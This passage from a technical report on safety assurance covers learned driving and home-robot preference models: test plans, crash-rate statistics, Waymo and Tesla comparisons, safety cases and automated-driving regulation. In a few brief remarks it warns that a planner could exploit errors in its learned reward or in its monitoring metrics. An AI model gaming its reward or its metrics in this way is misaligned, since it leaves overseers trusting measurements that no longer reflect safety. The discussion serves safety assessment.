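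| Short question set | Asks for the robot's choice just above and just below the risk at which it should slow down | All answers right | Scenes where the robot's actions do not follow its stated preference |
| Paired scenes | Runs one delivery in each of 300 new simulated households, with and without a toddler beside the route | The robot slows down for the toddler every time | Errors in fewer than 1% of households; differences between simulation and reality |
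| Adversarial search | Lets a program vary the scene 10,000 times, then reproduces any failures on a real robot | No unresolved failure that could injure someone | Failures that the program did not find |
| Rater groups | Asks 100 parents of small children, 100 older people and 100 other adults how fast the robot should pass them | No large difference, or a hard limit that protects the most vulnerable group | Groups that nobody recruited |
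| Physical trials | Runs 60 deliveries of lukewarm water past a child-sized dummy, first with the safety filter off and then 60 more with it on | No spill on the dummy in either set | A spill rate of up to 5% in each set |

The sample size in the simulated tests is the number of households. Running 300 deliveries in one household would provide a lot of evidence about one copy of the robot but almost none about what the next owner's robot will learn. If the manufacturer sells 10,000 robots after a faultless test on 300 households, as many as 100 of those robots could still make the wrong choice.

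If the robot fails any test, the manufacturer should fix the cause and repeat the whole plan with new households and new scenes. Reusing the old ones would show only that the developers had fixed the failures they already knew about.

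## Judging how much operating experience is enough

Tests before release show how a robot behaves in chosen scenarios, but only operation can show how often it will injure people in use. How much operation a manufacturer needs depends on how rare the harm is and how low a rate the manufacturer wants to prove.

### From an acceptable risk to a number of hours

A footnote in the EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles gives 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing an automated driving system to market. The European Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

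The rule of three applies to operating hours as well as test trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-7 deaths per hour takes 3/10^-7 hours, or 30 million hours, without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running 20 hours a day covers 7.3 million hours a year, so it would need about four years.

A perfect record is a harsh requirement, because even a very safe car can be unlucky. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none in a period with m expected deaths is e^(−m). A car ten times safer than the criterion would expect 0.3 deaths in 30 million hours, so it would have a 74% chance of passing and a 26% chance of failing. Allowing a death or two makes the test fairer but longer:

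| Deaths allowed | Hours needed | Time for 1,000 vehicles | Chance that a car ten times safer than the criterion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 4.1 years | 74% |
| 1 | 47 million | 6.5 years | 92% |
| 2 | 63 million | 8.6 years | 97% |

As with repeated tests before release, the manufacturer has to choose a row in advance and keep to it.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did the same calculation for miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To prove that its rate was no higher, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release.

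The American death rate has hardly changed since. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). At that rate, the requirement is 272 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, the rate equals 2.75 × 10^-7 deaths an hour, so the EU criterion is nearly three times as strict.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the national rate, that distance would result in about three deaths. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, which differ from the streets where Waymo mostly drives.

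Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The 95% intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method to Waymo's counts, and they ignore uncertainty in the human figure.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
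|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Front-to-rear crash with injury | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. It cannot yet adjust for time of day.

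The human benchmark also depends on how many crashes go unreported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes do, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, which is larger than the interval.

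Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles that crash. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but two vehicles crashed, which is one per 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles that crash, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Dividing crashes by total mileage would halve the human rate in this example and make an equally safe robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

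Outside researchers have reached a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample. The researchers had to judge which of 736 crashes a person would have reported, and kept only 22% of them.

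Waymo's advantage also differs by type of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than with human drivers. Waymo's current figures show a much smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. A car's braking style can affect these crashes whether it hits or is hit, so they are a sensible place to look for errors in a learned driving preference.

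Nobody can do these calculations for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish their driverless mileage and NHTSA does not require it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. This can reveal an unusual share of one type of crash, but not whether a company's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

### Tesla's faulty comparison

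Tesla's safety figures show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk displayed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew partly on a Reuters investigation to criticise the figures:

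- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but took the human figure from crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category.
- It compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that cars send automatically, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the transmitter.

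All of these choices can make Tesla look safer. If crashes that need a tow truck were three times as common as crashes that deploy an airbag, the first choice alone would make one of two identical fleets appear to crash 67% less often. The shorter window matters because a driver may take over when the car does something dangerous and still crash ten seconds later. Tesla's system may well have some advantage after correcting for these choices, but outsiders cannot calculate it without the mileage and crash data.

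The most informative comparison would be between the same cars with the system on and off. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car even when its automated driving makes it less safe than the same car with a human driver. They call this a risk subsidy. As an example, they cite a 2023 analysis in which Noah Goodall estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

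Waymo's cars have no human-driven mode in service to use as a baseline, but insurance claims allow a partial comparison with human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of latest-generation cars. Newer vehicles therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

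### Safer than whom?

The most common standard for "safe enough" is that an automated car must be safer than the average driver. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017 under the name "positive risk balance". The EU regulation similarly defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A strong argument for this standard is that delaying cars that are safer than people leads to avoidable deaths. A 2017 RAND report argued for releasing such cars once they were 10% safer.

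The public may want automated vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study in which people would tolerate a system four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 5.6 times lower than its benchmark.

The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful and competent driver is a stricter one. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to consider data on such driving, where available, when they set their acceptance criteria. These data are scarce, because police record which drivers crashed but nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo therefore uses reconstructed or simulated traffic conflicts to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver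 who is watching the hazard.

This standard is hard to turn into a crash rate, but it suits preference errors better than the average does. An assessor can apply it to a single event by asking whether a careful driver would have moved off while the pedestrian looked at a phone. If not, millions of uneventful miles do not make the decision acceptable. Koopman and Widen likewise treat negligent driving as a failure in its own right, even if the car reduces total harm.

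A third standard is that no group should be worse off. Total harm can fall while one group bears more risk. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death involves a car that rolled through a stop sign. Waymo's figures are reassuring for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as groups, but they do not list children or wheelchair users separately. Smaller groups need more evidence. If human drivers injure one wheelchair user per 100 million miles, robotaxis would have to drive 300 million miles without such an injury to show that they do no worse.

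Crash totals also leave out illegal or disruptive driving that injures nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus. The two senators asked NHTSA to collect reports of traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency services. They cited a report that five Waymo cars had blocked first responders at a shooting.

The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, but a rare event, such as a power cut that turns off the traffic lights or a bad software update, can affect hundreds of cars in the same hour. Koopman and Widen warn that such common causes could invalidate forecasts based on earlier miles.

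For the robotaxi, the average-driver standard is worth keeping as a minimum, but it is the least likely of the three standards to reveal the short wait at the crossing. The manufacturer should also judge the car's individual decisions against what a careful driver would do, and report results separately for people outside the car.

### Whether old miles count for a new preference model

The robotaxi's manufacturer may collect new ratings and release a retuned planner. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of its service so far. Studies of emergency braking similarly pool data from different manufacturers. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, through its release process and safety case.

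Pooling can hide a serious change. Suppose the robotaxi has the same record as Waymo, and a new preference model triples the rate of pedestrian injuries. Over 271.3 million miles, pedestrian injuries would rise from 7 to 21, but total injury crashes would rise by only 8%, and pedestrian injuries would still be 77% below the human benchmark. Ruling out the tripled rate would take about 39 million miles on the new version without a pedestrian injury. Waymo drove that far in a little over two months in the first half of 2026, but a fleet a tenth of the size would need nearly two years.

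The case for carrying evidence over from one software version to the next is partly practical. If a fleet of 1,000 vehicles receives an update every three months, each version runs for only 1.8 million hours, so no version could reach 30 million. Much of the car also stays the same. Retuning the planner does not change the brakes, so the old miles remain good evidence about them.

The case for starting again is that a preference model influences decisions everywhere. A small change in how it values waiting can alter the car's behaviour at every crossing. It can also put the car in situations that the old planner avoided, and the old miles provide no evidence about those.

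Conservative Bayesian methods offer a compromise. The assessor states how confident they are in a few claims about the new version, then assumes the least favourable possibility consistent with those claims. Suppose the old version's record and tests justify 95% confidence that its death rate was at most 10^-8 per hour, a tenth of the EU criterion, and an engineering review gives 90% confidence that the new version is no worse. In the least favourable case, the two claims are never both wrong, so the 5% and 10% doubts add up to 15%, and the assessor can be only 85% confident that the new version's rate is at most 10^-8 per hour.

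The new version then runs for t hours without a death. The worst case puts all of the assessor's confidence, θ, on a rate of exactly 10^-8 (written ε) and all the doubt on a rate just above the criterion of 10^-7 (written p). Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the new version meets the criterion:

θ × e^(−εt) / (θ × e^(−εt) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pt))

With θ = 0.85, this reaches 95% after about 13 million hours, less than half of the 30 million needed without earlier evidence. But if the review gives only 60% confidence that the new version is no worse, θ falls to 0.55 and the requirement returns to about 30 million hours, so the old record no longer reduces it.

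The saving therefore depends almost entirely on the review, and an assessor needs a good reason for the 90%. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that when new software replaces old, using the old software's estimated reliability as the starting point can produce overoptimistic conclusions, even if the assessor is certain that the new software is more reliable.

To support the review, the manufacturer can replay recorded drives and find every decision that the new planner would make differently. The old miles can count where the two versions agree, but the changed decisions need new evidence. Replay is limited because a recorded pedestrian reacted to the old car and might have reacted differently to one that moved off sooner. The manufacturer also has to know which version was running at each event, and the EU regulation helps by requiring every recorded event to identify the software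 present at the time.

### Signs that come before crashes

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an update is safe, so manufacturers also use leading indicators, such as near misses, which measure risky situations before anyone gets hurt. The robotaxi fleet in the earlier example meets 60,000 distracted pedestrians a day. If 1 encounter in 10,000 ends in a near miss, the fleet has about 6 a day, or 42 a week. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 84 in its first week, far more than chance would explain.

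An indicator is useful only if it is connected to real crashes. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, tested several indicators on SHRP2, an American dataset of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

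Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883. Time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed, scored 0.832. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Time to collision does not flag a car following two metres behind another at the same speed, although the driver has almost no room for error.

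An indicator with an AUC of 0.883 is good but still raises many false alarms. It might, for example, flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one piece of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the indicator would raise about 25,000 false alarms for each crash it flagged. A manufacturer therefore cannot use headway to predict a particular crash, but can still compare how often two versions follow too closely.

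The Commission's figures come from human drivers, and the connection they show may be weaker for a robotaxi that reacts faster. Headway also has no bearing on how long a car waits for a pedestrian. To assess that decision, the manufacturer could count how often the car brakes hard just after moving off, and how often a pedestrian stops or steps back as the car starts. It should keep these measures out of the planner's reward, so that the planner does not learn to exploit their errors.

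### What to count in a home

A home robot's manufacturer starts with much less data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that any safety rate needs both outcomes and exposure, meaning how much of the risky activity took place. Governments estimate how many miles cars travel, which provides the exposure for crash rates. For household products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates injuries from emergency department records at about 100 hospitals, but these records do not show how often people used the products safely, so by themselves they cannot give a rate such as scalds per cup of tea made.

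This is also why there is no human baseline like Waymo's. Nobody knows how many hot drinks people carry past toddlers each year, and most people with small burns never go to a hospital. It is unclear what to compare the robot with, since the alternative might be a healthy adult, a frail owner with shaky hands, or going without tea. A manufacturer could collect a baseline by observing a sample of households before the robot arrives. Otherwise it has to justify an absolute target or compare the robot with its own earlier versions.

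Scanlon and colleagues cite a rule from insurance that a unit of exposure should be proportional to the expected loss and easy to verify. Hours switched on are not proportional to the expected loss, because they include time spent charging, when the robot won't scald anyone. The number of hot drinks delivered is a better unit, and the number delivered with another person near the route is better still.

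Personalisation makes a fleet average especially misleading. Suppose 10,000 home robots each make six hot deliveries a day, and the target is at most one scalded visitor per million deliveries. The fleet makes three million deliveries in 50 days, enough to prove the target if nobody gets hurt. But in 50 of the homes, the robot has learned to hurry past toddlers, with a 1 in 100 chance of a scald each time, while the other robots wait until the child has moved away. If a toddler is present for 1 delivery in 100, those 50 homes have 150 dangerous deliveries over the 50 days, and the expected number of scalds is 1.5. That is 0.5 per million deliveries across the fleet, half the permitted rate, and there is a 22% chance that no scald occurs.

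A single household also cannot collect enough evidence about its own robot. A year of 2,190 deliveries without a spill rules out only spill rates above about 1 in 730.

The manufacturer should therefore record the following, separately for deliveries with and without a visitor or child nearby:

- hot deliveries, and the robot's speed and distance as it passes each person
- spills, including those that hurt nobody
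- occasions when somebody stops the robot, steps out of its way or pulls a child back
- injuries of any severity, with a way for visitors to report them
- the software version and the date when the learned preferences last changed

Collecting most of this data requires cameras or other sensors that watch people at home. The robot can reduce the intrusion by counting events itself and sending only totals, but it would then have to recognise its own near misses, such as almost scalding a toddler. A robot that fails to detect children would report few near misses with them, so the manufacturer needs some households that agree to let people check the recordings.

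## Getting a self-driving vehicle approved

Before a robotaxi carries passengers, someone has to decide whether its test results and operating record are good enough. Manufacturers often present this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and splits it into narrower claims until a test, a calculation or an operating record can support each one directly.

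Countries differ in who judges the argument. Where the law requires *type approval*, an authority must approve the design before anyone may sell the vehicle. Under *self-certification*, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the rules, and the authority may check later.

A good safety case also lists its *defeaters*, the doubts that, if correct, would show that a claim is false or that its evidence doesn't support it. For example, 300 trials without an error support a claim about the planner's error rate, but not if the developer picked the scenes after seeing which ones the planner passed.

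### A safety case for the robotaxi

The top claim might read: "On the approved streets, at up to 50 km/h, version 4 of the planner drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and puts no group of road users at unreasonable risk." The claim includes the version number because evidence about one version of the planner may not apply to a retuned one.

The table below covers only the preference model, and its figures are illustrative. A complete safety case would also cover the brakes, sensors, cybersecurity and much else.

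| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The raters understood the risk in the clips | Their estimates of how often pedestrians step out match the recordings; highlighting the phone does not change their choices | The recordings come from districts where pedestrians are unusually careful |
| The planner learned the raters' preference and not a cue that happened to accompany it | No wrong choice in 300 new pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone | The planner recognises simulated phones but misses real ones at night |
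| The planner's search does not exploit errors in what it learned | Raters find no unsafe plan among 1,000 that the planner chose | A later update makes the planner compare twice as many candidate plans |
| A wrong preference cannot break a hard limit | Engineers reverse the planner's preferences on a test track, and the safety filter blocks every dangerous action | The filter and the planner use the same pedestrian detector |
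| Pedestrians face no more risk than they would from careful drivers | The injury record of version 3, plus new tests of every decision that version 4 makes differently | Replayed pedestrians cannot react to the new version |
| Monitoring will reveal remaining errors early | Weekly counts of hard braking just after moving off and of pedestrians who step back | The car does not record near misses that it fails to recognise |

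If most raters change their choice once testers highlight the phone, the claim about the raters is false, and good results elsewhere in the table cannot make up for it.

The manufacturer could collect new ratings and retune the planner, but it would have to repeat much of the testing for the resulting version 5. It could instead impose a longer minimum wait as a hard limit. The safety case would then no longer depend on the raters being right about short waits, but it would depend much more on the safety filter, so the doubt about the shared detector would become the most important one.

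A rough calculation shows how much that doubt matters. Suppose the planner and the filter have separate detectors, each of which misses 1 distracted pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters, or about every 17 days in the fleet with 60,000 encounters a day. But if half of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, such as low sun, both miss the same person once in about 2,000 encounters, or about 30 times a day. Most of these misses would not end in a collision, but an assessor should still ask for evidence that the two detectors fail for different reasons.

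Confidence in the top claim is also lower than confidence in each claim that supports it. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six claims, the doubts could add up to 30%, leaving 70% confidence that all six are true. Even if all six are true, the top claim could be false, because the hazard analysis may have missed a hazard.

### What the published methods require

Three published documents set out what such an argument should contain. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It has long lists of hazards, design topics and common mistakes, and the manufacturer has to address each item or explain why it does not apply. It sets no pass marks or minimum number of test miles, but it requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in operation.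 For example, if the robotaxi's rate of hard braking just after moving off rises above the level assumed in the safety case, the manufacturer has to revisit the claim even if nobody has been hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, then specifies and collects training data and checks it against them. The developer also analyses how the component could produce unsafe outputs and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. A data requirement for the robotaxi might be that at least 5% of the clips show a pedestrian looking at a phone, including some in which the pedestrian steps into the road.

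AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, gives the most detailed instructions for a single learned component. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument. The people who verify the model use data that its developers have not seen.

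AMLAS also calls for accurate data, but accuracy is harder to define for preferences than for objects. An object label is wrong if it marks a pedestrian as a lamp post, but a preference label can accurately record a rater's choice of the short wait even if the rater overlooked the phone. A developer who applies AMLAS to a preference model should therefore add a requirement about the raters, for example that at least 95% of them can say afterwards where the pedestrian was looking.

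None of the three documents specifies how long a car should wait for a pedestrian. The manufacturer has to propose an answer, and whoever judges the safety case has to decide whether to accept that answer.

### The two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share a technical basis but differ in legal effect. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

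The global regulation is already in place. Twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU and the United States, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to *ADS* (2026), a record from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

Regulation 185 still has to get through a six-month objection period. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation stands unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force sooner, in about a month.

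Both regulations cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined operating domain, including those that may hand control back to a driver. They require four main things of the manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures and responsibilities for safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life
- a safety case
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads
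- monitoring in service, with reports of safety-related events to the authority

Vehicles also need to store data about how the system drove. The draft global regulation, analysed in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical performance thresholds. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

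A self-driving vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves it to the manufacturer to explain how it applies this standard, and does not presume that any one approach is better than another. The manufacturer's choice of reference driver can determine whether the vehicle meets the standard. Suppose that when a pedestrian near a crossing looks down at a phone, drivers in recorded traffic wait a median of 1.5 seconds and driving instructors wait 4 seconds. A robotaxi that waits 2 seconds is more careful than the typical recorded driver but less careful than the instructors. The authority should therefore ask which reference driver the manufacturer chose, and why, before it looks at the results.

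The car must comply with traffic law. This rules out a learned habit of rolling through stop signs, but it does not settle how long to wait for someone standing near a crossing who has not stepped onto it. Many of a preference model's decisions involve situations like this, where several actions are legal but some are much safer than others.

The regulations are technology-neutral, so a learned planner has to meet the same requirements as a hand-written one. This keeps the rules from quickly going out of date, but it gives an authority little help in assessing a learned component. In 2024 the British government told the forum that several of its regulations required a functional safety assessment, but that no UN framework existed for assessing AI in a safety-critical system (DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024)). A UN group on AI has since drafted definitions, use cases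 and a description of emerging practices, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

Learning in use is the least settled of these matters. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that software updates from AI functions not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. The robotaxi's frozen planner fits this recommendation because the manufacturer can submit each new version. A car that adapted its driving to its owner's takeovers would fit only if the adaptation were too small to count as significant, or if the approval covered every setting the adaptation could reach. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the work programme for amending the two regulations includes "software parameter adaptation" and thresholds for system updates. Final drafts of the amendments are due by January 2029.

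Authorities will also have to apply Regulation 185 even though some of its requirements had no matching provision for assessing them, as British officials reported in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain has also raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the car. One audit could then serve several car makers, but companies might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear, according to the British paper. For example, if a supplier had tuned the robotaxi's planner, the car maker might never see the raters' instructions.

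Mutual recognition makes the quality of each review more important. According to UNECE, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for authorities' competence also applied to countries that recognise an approval granted elsewhere, and Britain replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. A manufacturer could therefore seek out the most lenient authority that meets the requirements, and pedestrians in other countries would depend on that authority's judgement.

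### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which yet sets rules specific to automated driving. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it finds a defect. According to its notice on the draft UN text, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start its national process for incorporating a new regulation, and to explain why in writing if it decides it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own rules.

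One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". A brake standard can specify a stopping distance, but it is much harder to specify objectively what makes an argument convincing.

The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would make a safety case compulsory. Representative Bob Latta introduced it as H.R. 7390 in February 2026, after versions from 2017 and 2021 failed to become law. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), offered that month, would prohibit the sale of an automated driving system without a safety case. It would also require NHTSA to issue a standard by 30 September 2027 that requires a safety case for each version of the system.

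The safety case would have to include the manufacturer's hazard analyses, its acceptance criteria and an analysis of how the system performed against them. The text lists the safety management system, the procedures for controlling changes and the monitoring of vehicles in use as optional, but the UN regulations make safety management and monitoring compulsory.

The manufacturer would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. One is that the system "can comply" with state and local traffic law. Read literally, this would not exclude a preference error, because a car that has learned to roll through stop signs is still able to stop. The text lets NHTSA define and interpret the competencies, so the agency could close this gap. It should make clear that the manufacturer has to show what the car does in traffic as well as what it is able to do.

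Another competency is to respond "appropriately" to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, which analyses an earlier draft, notes that reasonable manufacturers and regulators may disagree about what such words mean. It adds that disputes could arise if NHTSA rejects a safety case for failing to establish a competency. For the robotaxi, such a dispute could be about whether a two-second wait beside a distracted pedestrian is appropriate.

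No one would have to approve the safety case before the cars went on sale. NHTSA would see it on request, possibly after a crash. Under the draft that Sidley analysed, states could not ban the sale of a system if its manufacturer had developed a safety case for it, although they might still regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence. This would remove some existing outside checks without adding a federal check before release.

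The substitute text would improve the safety evidence available after vehicles are released. Manufacturers would report serious crashes to a national database and, every quarter, the miles driven with the system on. If NHTSA made the figures public, outsiders could calculate crash rates for companies that do not publish their mileage.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It has proposed chapters on safety cases, safety management and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions, and is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

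### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national authorisation on top of the vehicle's technical approval. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This is more realistic than demanding perfect compliance, but the Act leaves the government to decide how low the risk must be.

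Ministers also have to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim would let the government reject a planner that imitates average drivers. Neither aim refers to particular groups of road users, so the statement itself would have to rule out a car that reduces total injuries but puts pedestrians at more risk.

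A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, has to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A robotaxi service whose passengers have no driving duties also needs a licensed operator. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform Britain's technical requirements and the Act to provide the system for authorisation, licensing and oversight. In July 2026 the government still had to develop much of the secondary legislation and guidance.

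China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. Chinese experts have also presented a method for testing compliance with traffic rules, which divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads (UNECE's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*). Assessors can apply such criteria consistently, but the criteria cover preference errors only where a traffic rule determines the right action.

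The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who judges safety, and when | Level of safety | Traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority, before sale | At least a competent and careful human driver | The car must comply |
| United States now | The manufacturer, before sale; NHTSA may investigate later | Existing vehicle standards and no safety defect | State and local law applies |
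| SELF DRIVE Act, February 2026 text | The manufacturer, before sale; NHTSA may request the safety case | "Meets the need for motor vehicle safety" | The car must be able to comply |
| British Act | The government, before authorisation | At least careful and competent human drivers, with safer roads overall | Acceptably low risk of an infraction |

The EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles is still in force. The European Commission last consolidated it in March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system.

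### When one model does the whole driving task

Many safety cases divide the car into parts, with separate claims about how it detects a pedestrian, predicts what the pedestrian will do, and chooses its path. An end-to-end system uses one AI model for everything from perception to decision, so engineers may have no separate outputs to test.

Japan raised the problem in a paper for the UN drafting group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper says that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less because they depend less on detailed maps. It also says that their decisions are hard to interpret, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposes that the group identify and discuss the main issues, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the regulations. It has not yet proposed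 any specific requirement.

When a robotaxi uses a preference model, the cause of a mistake is harder to identify if the system is end-to-end rather than built from separate components. Suppose an end-to-end robotaxi moves off in front of a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. It may have failed to detect the phone, misjudged the chance that the person would step out, or given too much weight to the delay. An engineer would fix the first fault with better perception data, the second with better data on pedestrians, and the third with new ratings. Recorded outputs from separate components would usually narrow down the cause. Without them, the engineer has to replay the scene, changing one detail at a time, such as how visible the phone is, and infer the cause from how the car's behaviour changes.

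An end-to-end model can still have a safety case, because paired scenes, fleet records and tests of the safety filter don't require access to the model's internal steps. But its claims have to be about behaviour in stated conditions, and the safety filter needs its own pedestrian detector.

The Netherlands has instead proposed auditing how a company develops its AI. The proposed AI management system would cover data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the October 2026 presentation describes the system as an addition to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would avoid the need for AI tests on each product and for new approval when a model is updated.

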